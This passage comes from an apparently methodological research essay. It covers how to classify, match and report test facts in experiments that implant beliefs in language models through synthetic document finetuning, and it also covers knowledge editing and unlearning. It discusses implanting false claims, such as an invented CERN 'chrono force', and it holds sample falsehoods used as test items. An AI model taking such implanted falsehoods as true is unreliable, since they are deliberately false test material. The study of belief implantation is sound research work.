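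Sutradhar and Roger say that post-cutoff facts have no prior to overcome. If so, they should be easy to implant on the rival view. But under push-back they were a weak point of prompt-conditioned SDF, along with egregious facts, which are supposed to have the strongest priors against them. However, the researchers didn't report a prior for each fact, and a model has good reason to doubt a post-cutoff event as unlikely as the discovery of a new force of nature.

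Their test of real and unreal entities provides another hint. Qwen3-8B's odds of calling an invented entity real were about four times its odds of calling a known fictional one real before SDF, and almost eight times afterward. The starting gap accounts for much of the final gap but perhaps not all of it, which fits the importance of familiarity in P-StaT.

### Three meanings of a middling probability

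A prior near 0.5 causes particular trouble for the rival view, because a model can arrive at it for at least three reasons.

The training data may contain almost nothing about the subject, such as a minor asteroid, which gives the model little basis for favouring either answer. The data may also conflict, as when many documents support a claim and just as many contradict it. Or the statement may have no settled truth value, like one about Norminsk, or may be true on one reading and false on another, like one about Hogwarts.

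Ignorance and conflict should lead to different responses to new evidence. Imagine a simple learner that keeps a count s of reasons for a claim and a count r of reasons against it, and believes the claim with probability s / (s + r). It then reads ten supporting documents:

| Reason for the 0.5 | Starting counts | Belief after ten documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 1 for, 1 against | 11 / 12 = 0.92 |
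| Conflicting evidence | 100 for, 100 against | 110 / 210 = 0.52 |

Language models don't keep counts like this, but the example shows why two statements with equal probabilities may not be equally resistant to change. If a statement has no truth value, it isn't clear that any number of documents should settle whether it's true, unless they also establish that its subject exists.

Editing a model can also create conflict. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that a model finetuned on an updated fact may produce the new answer but accept both the old and new answers as correct when asked to check them. If researchers only compare the two answers with each other, two equally strong answers each get a share of 0.5, and so do two equally weak ones. Asking about each answer separately would distinguish a model that accepts both from one that accepts neither.

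A three-way probe, which scores a statement as true, false or neither, helps with statements that lack a truth value. Suppose it gives one statement 0.45 for true, 0.45 for false and 0.10 for neither, and gives another 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Comparing only the true and false scores puts both statements at 0.5, although the probe is split between true and false on the first and classifies the second as neither. But a high score for "neither" may only reflect an unfamiliar name.

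### The decisive experiment

No published study seems to have matched all these kinds of fact on prior belief and then applied the same editor to them. Such an experiment would test the rival view directly.

Researchers would collect many candidates of each kind, measure the model's prior for each, and keep sets of facts with similar priors. Surprising truths and common misconceptions would be especially useful, because a truth that sounds false can have the same prior as a falsehood that sounds true. Wen and colleagues used both to separate what is true from what sounds true. Researchers would then implant each fact in a separate copy of the model, using the same number and style of documents, and measure belief depth.

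If d is the share of answers that fit the implanted fact, p is the prior and k is the kind, they could fit

logit(d) = a + b × logit(p) + cₖ, where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z))

The number cₖ is the effect of kind k at an equal prior, measured against a reference kind for which c is 0. If the rival view is right, every cₖ should be close to 0. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and p = 0.2, the formula gives a score of about 0.58 for the reference kind and about 0.79 for a kind with c = 1. In that case, researchers would lose information by ignoring the kind, even though the prior is the same.

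Measurement error could create a false difference between kinds. Suppose the prior is usually near 0.05 for contradicted falsehoods and near 0.5 for post-cutoff facts, and researchers match items from the two kinds at a measured prior of 0.25. They will tend to pick falsehoods whose priors were measured too high and post-cutoff facts whose priors were measured too low, so the true priors would still differ. Measuring the priors again with new questions after matching would reveal this.

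Some kinds of test fact may not overlap enough in prior belief to be matched. It may be impossible to find a rare truth to which a model assigns as low a prior probability as it does to the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and adjusting for prior belief with a formula can't make up for the missing cases. The comparison should therefore cover only the range of priors that the kinds share.

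The cost is manageable. At 80 dollars per fact, documents for twenty facts of each of six kinds would cost about 9,600 dollars, or about 1,900 dollars with GPT-4.1 Nano, which Slocum and colleagues also priced. Training 120 copies of the model would cost extra.

The experiment should include challenges as well as direct questions, because a difference might appear only when the model is challenged. Even at equal priors, a model asked to criticise a contradicted falsehood can recall a competing claim from its training data, but it has no such claim to recall for an invented fact. If contradicted falsehoods do as well as invented facts on direct questions but worse under criticism, the prior would be enough to predict whether a model adopts a claim but not whether it keeps it.

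## How to classify, match and report test facts

Before matching test facts on prior belief, researchers have to record how the facts differ in other ways. Existing test sets differ in which properties they record, so the same claim can end up in quite different groups.

### What existing schemes sort on

Slocum and colleagues sort their false claims by plausibility and date. Dies and colleagues sort statements into true, false and neither, and divide the last group into familiar fiction and unfamiliar invented names. PopQA ranks subjects by their Wikipedia page views. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) count how often a fact's subject and answer appear within 200 tokens of each other in OLMo-7B's training data, and divide facts into three equal groups.

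Research on unlearning mostly separates real subjects from invented ones. *Confess What You Know* (2026) explains that when a benchmark uses invented people, researchers first train the model on facts about them, so they know what it has to forget. Benchmarks with real people rely on whatever the model already knows.

The false CERN claim from Sutradhar and Roger, about a "chrono force" that acts only on very fast particles, shows how much these schemes can differ.

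| Scheme | Where the CERN claim belongs |
|---|---|
| Plausibility and date | Post-cutoff |
| True, false or neither | False, because CERN announced no such thing, or neither, because the force is made up |
| Popularity of the subject | Popular, because CERN is famous |
| Frequency of subject and answer together | Lowest group |
| Real or invented subject | Both, because CERN is real and the force isn't |

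The post-cutoff label is the most misleading, because claims that share it can have very different priors, as two examples probably do. Slocum and colleagues describe such claims as often plausible before any editing, and their claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 is plausible. The CERN claim is not, because protons in CERN's largest accelerator travel at more than 99.9% of the speed of light, so physicists should have noticed the force it describes long ago. A model that has read about particle physics could work that out.

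The three-way scheme has a similar problem. Dies and colleagues used token probabilities to estimate how familiar each kind of statement was. True statements were the most familiar on average, followed by false ones, fiction and invented statements. Comparing "false" with "neither" therefore also compares more familiar statements with less familiar ones.

### A record for each test fact

Researchers can avoid these problems by recording each property separately. The record below combines the existing schemes. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the evidence for some fields is much better than for others.

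| Field | What to record | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Truth value and date | True, false or unsettled, and the period for which this holds | Scoring requires it, but no experiment has isolated an effect of truth on belief |
| Frame | The real world or a named story | SDF affected known fiction and invented names differently in the same models |
| Presence of the claim | A count or estimate of passages that assert it | Good for recall, from models retrained without the relevant documents |
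| Presence of the subject | A count or estimate of passages about it | Fairly good, though most comparisons also vary the claim |
| Presence of a rival | The most common incompatible claim, and its count | Indirect |
| Position relative to the cutoff | The date of the event and the latest date in the training data | One comparison of a few facts, which also differ in plausibility |
| Prior belief | The normalised probability before editing, with the questions used | Good for predicting the success of SDF |
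| Confidence | High, medium or low for every label above, with a reason | None needed, since this field describes the labels |

The truth and frame fields depend only on the statement, so they stay the same when researchers change models. The presence, cutoff and prior fields also depend on the model, so researchers have to fill them in again for each model.

The next table shows the completed record for four statements and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023. Its training data isn't public, so the presence labels are estimates. The priors are guesses that a researcher would replace with measurements. Confidence is in brackets.

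| Field | Indonesia withdrew its BRICS application in January 2025 | CERN announced a "chrono force" in March 2026 | The city of Lima is located in the United States | Snozzberry is a type of berry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and date | False, since Indonesia joined that month (high) | False (high) | True of Lima, Ohio, and false of Lima, Peru (low) | True in Roald Dahl's fiction (medium) |
| Frame | Real (high) | Real, with an invented force (high) | Real (high) | Fictional (high) |
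| Claim | Absent (high) | Absent (high) | Present (high) | Present (medium) |
| Subject | Common (high) | CERN common, the force absent (high) | Common (high) | Present but uncommon (medium) |
| Rival | Absent (medium) | No direct rival, but much physics counts against it (medium) | Very common (high) | Probably absent (low) |
| Cutoff | After (high) | After (high) | Before (high) | Before (high) |
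| Prior | Middling or higher (low) | Very low (medium) | Low unless the question mentions Ohio (medium) | Depends on the frame (low) |

The record separates the Indonesian claim from the CERN claim, although both are false and post-cutoff. It also shows which statements need rewriting before use. Dies and colleagues give Lima as an example of an ambiguous name. In 10 of their 21 models, ambiguous statements were a recurring theme among the truths that the model stopped accepting. Adding "Ohio" would settle the truth label, but the researcher would then have to fill in the rival claim again, because the one about Peru would be irrelevant. Similarly, the snozzberry statement should begin "In Roald Dahl's fiction".

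When rewriting an item can't remove the doubt about its label, a researcher can analyse the results with and without the low-confidence items. If a conclusion changes when those items are removed, it depends on their labels.

### Building matched twins

Researchers can use the record to build matched twins, pairs of facts that differ in only one property. For truth, this means writing the true and false versions together. If researchers instead collect true statements from one source and have a model make up the false ones, the two groups will differ in style as well as truth.

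TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, shows how hard it is to remove such differences. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The TruthfulQA team then released a two-option version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. They chose the false answers by hand and, where possible, kept them similar to the true ones in format and length.

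That didn't remove every clue. *Judging by the Cover* trained a classifier on six features of the answer text, covering negation, hedging, length and variety of words. Without seeing the questions, the classifier identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Among the true answers, 25% open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can recognise made-up answers, had much stronger clues. Its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3, and the same six features separated them with an AUROC of 0.973.

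#### Swapping answers and drawing them at random

For real facts, swapping the answers of two true statements can avoid such clues. "Surat is in India" and "Palembang is in Indonesia" become "Surat is in Indonesia" and "Palembang is in India". Each city and each country then appears in one true statement and one false one, so no single word indicates the truth. The combination of city and country still might indicate it, since a model could predict from the spelling of "Palembang" that the name is Indonesian.

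When researchers invent facts, they can draw the answers at random. Krishnan and colleagues made 10,000 biographies this way, drawing each person's birthday, birth city, university, employer and other details from lists, so a person's name doesn't help predict the employer. To make a false twin, a researcher would draw a second employer from the same list. The results of die rolls and coin flips offer the same control, and they are real facts.

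Letting a language model choose the details is riskier. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU. They finetuned Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions it hadn't trained on, although learning about one invented person shouldn't help with another. This happened even though TOFU's creators had fixed some details in advance to make the invented authors less predictable.

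#### Checking with a model that lacks the knowledge

Every set of twins should pass the kind of check used in the Phi-1.5 experiment. A model without the relevant knowledge shouldn't be able to tell which twin is true. With 100 independent pairs, guessing gives between about 40 and 60 correct answers in 95% of cases, so a score of 70 would mean that the wording or plausibility of the twins helps the model pick the true one.

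*Judging by the Cover* cites a study by Chandak and colleagues in which a finetuned 4-billion-parameter model reached 83% on the two-option TruthfulQA without the questions. That result is hard to interpret, because a language model may know from its training that an answer is true even if it can't see the question. A classifier that uses only word counts or surface features doesn't have this problem. For invented facts, researchers can use any model that hasn't trained on them, and for post-cutoff facts, they can use an older model.

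Comparisons across the cutoff need a separate check because writing changes over time. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, studied tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. One compares Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages about events after the start of 2023. A classifier based on word counts recognised 94.7% of the older pages while misclassifying 5% of the newer ones. The best published method that used the language model recognised only 43.2% at the same error rate.

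Choosing older and newer facts that are closer together in time reduces the differences between them but doesn't remove them all. Research papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain terms such as "GPT-4". A truth probe that behaves differently on older and newer facts may therefore be responding to dates or vocabulary. It's safer to compare facts of the same form, such as who won the same annual prize in consecutive years.

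If a set fails the check, researchers can rewrite the pairs or remove the worst ones. The method in *Judging by the Cover* repeatedly removes the pair that most reinforces the clues the classifier relies on, then restores any pairs found to be harmless. It kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs and lowered the AUROC of the six-feature classifier from 0.715 to 0.528. The ranking of 14 models changed little (rank correlation 0.915). The method removes only the clues that someone thought to measure, and it discards 40% of the data.

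### Reporting scores by kind

Even well-matched facts can give a misleading result if researchers average over kinds. Suppose two hypothetical editing methods have these success rates:

| | Post-cutoff facts | Contradicted falsehoods | Average if 80% of items are post-cutoff | Average if 20% are post-cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Method B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

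Method A wins on the first mix and loses on the second, although neither method has changed. The two tie when two thirds of the items are post-cutoff. A benchmark's designers can therefore unintentionally decide which method wins by collecting more facts of one kind.

Researchers should first report a separate score for each kind of fact. If they need a single number, they should weight the scores according to the intended use and fix the weights before seeing the results. A developer who wants to keep a model up to date would give most of the weight to new facts, since only about a tenth of the changes counted in Wikidata replaced an old answer. Someone who wants to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors would give nearly all the weight to contradicted falsehoods.

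When methods share training settings, the choice of settings can also reverse their ranking. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two unlearning methods, RMU and KL Min, on a model that processes images and text. RMU clearly won at a learning rate of 0.00001, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005. Each method therefore needs its own tuning, on facts left out of the final score.

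### Correcting for the starting score

Kinds of fact also differ in how well an unedited model already scores. A simple correction divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

corrected score = (after − before) / (1 − before)

If the score on plausible post-cutoff facts rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the corrected score is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. If the score on contradicted falsehoods rises from 0.05 to 0.90, the corrected score is 0.85 / 0.95, or 0.89. Both final scores are 0.90, but the second edit produced a larger share of the possible increase.

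Pohl and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers on CounterFact, and unedited GPT-J scored 0.614, probably because many of the prompts test facts that should stay the same. Correcting for this baseline lowers MEMIT's score from 0.866 to 0.65 and that of LoRA, a finetuning method, from 0.688 to 0.19. On RippleEdits, the unedited model scored 0.543 and MEMIT 0.475. MEMIT's corrected score is −0.15, which shows that editing made the score worse, something readers couldn't tell from the raw 0.475 alone.

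The correction has two weaknesses. First, it magnifies errors when the starting score is high. If the starting score is exactly 0.70, an error of 0.05 in the final score becomes an error of 0.17 after correction. Second, it relies on one way of measuring progress, and another can rank the same results differently. A rise from 0.90 to 0.96 has a higher corrected score (0.60) than a rise from 0.05 to 0.50 (0.47), but the first multiplies the odds by less than 3 and the second by 19. Researchers should therefore publish the scores before and after editing as well as the corrected score.

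### Refusals and small samples

The clearest way to report refusals is to give four counts for each kind of fact: answers that fit the tested claim, answers that fit its rival, ambiguous answers and refusals. These counts should add up to the same total for every model. Sutradhar and Roger partly do this by calculating rates over all pairs of facts and questions.

Readers can use these counts to work out how much refusals could matter. In the earlier example of 100 questions about post-cutoff events, the unedited model gave 35 false answers, 15 true ones and 50 refusals. If it had answered every question, its rate of false answers would have been between 35% and 85%. The finetuned model gave 76 false answers, 4 true ones and 20 refusals, so its range is 76% to 96%. The ranges overlap, so a greater willingness to answer could explain the whole rise. Asking the models to choose between two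 fixed answers would narrow the ranges, as would comparing only the questions that both models answered.

Small samples are a problem throughout this field. In Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probe test, two of the five pre-cutoff falsehoods were detectable and none of the post-cutoff ones were. If there were also five post-cutoff falsehoods and the date made no difference, both detectable ones would still be pre-cutoff 22% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the share of pre-cutoff falsehoods that are not detectable runs from about 23% to 88%. This result justifies a larger test, but reporting it as a percentage without the count would make it look much more certain.

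Asking more questions about the same facts doesn't solve this. Sutradhar and Roger ask eight questions about each of 25 facts in some tests, or 200 in total. Answers about the same fact tend to agree, so they aren't 200 independent observations. If the correlation between two answers about one fact is ρ and there are m questions per fact, the effective sample size is

effective sample = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

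With ρ = 0.5, 200 answers carry only as much information as 200 / 4.5, or about 44, independent answers. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole facts or pairs, as Sutradhar and Roger do in their test of real and unreal entities. With 24 pairs, the 95% interval for the separation score after SDF is 0.888 to 0.953 for known fiction and 0.534 to 0.705 for invented entities, a difference large enough to detect with a sample this small.

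### Do more categories leave too few items in each?

A critic could object that dividing facts by every property in the record makes small samples even smaller. Six yes-or-no properties give 64 combinations, so a set of 640 facts would average only ten per combination, and many combinations would have none.

Researchers don't have to analyse every combination separately. They can choose one or two properties to vary and record the others. A regression can then use all 640 facts to estimate the average effect of each property. With six properties, it needs only seven coefficients, one for each property plus an intercept. Matching also reduces the number of items needed. If scores within matched pairs correlate at 0.8, comparing the pairs takes only a fifth as many items as an equally precise comparison of unmatched groups.

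The objection is right about interactions. If a rival claim makes a fact harder to implant only when the fact is also well known, an analysis of average effects will miss this. A regression also can't separate the effects of properties that always occur together. If all of the older facts in a set have rivals in the training text and none of the post-cutoff facts do, the set can't show whether date or rivalry is responsible for a difference, however many facts it contains. The record at least shows researchers which missing combinations to collect.

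### Which distinctions each use needs

For training a truth probe, the most important distinctions are between truth, familiarity and frame. The training set should contain true and false statements about both famous and obscure subjects, with and without "not". Researchers should decide how to label fiction before training, or leave it out of the training set and report the probe's scores on it separately. Dates matter less for training, but researchers should test the probe separately on recent facts before using it on them.

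Editing benchmarks need to separate facts that replace an old answer from facts that add a new one. They also need dated truth labels so that they don't reward outdated answers. Any benchmark meant to test updating should include true facts that the unedited model gets wrong.

Prior belief and the presence of a rival are the essential fields for evaluating SDF, because they bear on whether the model comes to believe a claim and whether it still believes the claim after criticism. A study should also implant some true facts as a control, using documents of the same style and number.

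Unlearning depends heavily on how often the model saw a fact and when it learned it. Krishnan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on their random biographies, with one group of people appearing ten times as often as another. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about an attribute, such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a biography instead, it retained about 20 percentage points more for the frequent group. A test using only questions would have missed this difference. Frequent facts were also harder to remove from OLMo-7B.

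Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks with matched invented ones that they had taught the models through finetuning. The models lost most of their knowledge of the invented subjects within the first pass of unlearning, but lost their knowledge of the real ones much more slowly. Because the models had also learned the invented facts last, this comparison can't show that being invented makes a fact easier to forget. Restoring the weights from before finetuning would be enough to remove those facts, but no such shortcut exists for facts learned during pretraining. Krishnan and colleagues also used only invented biographies, but their models learned them in pretraining, and the frequent ones were hard to erase. Teaching a model invented facts and real facts it didn't know in the same way would separate the effect of being invented from the effect of being learned last.

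An unlearning benchmark also has to record which other facts imply the one being removed. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, Eval-DU, which uses 48 logical rules and 700 facts about 100 invented people to test whether a model can still deduce a deleted fact from what it has kept. For example, deleting who someone's mother is doesn't remove the information if the model still has the mother's list of children.
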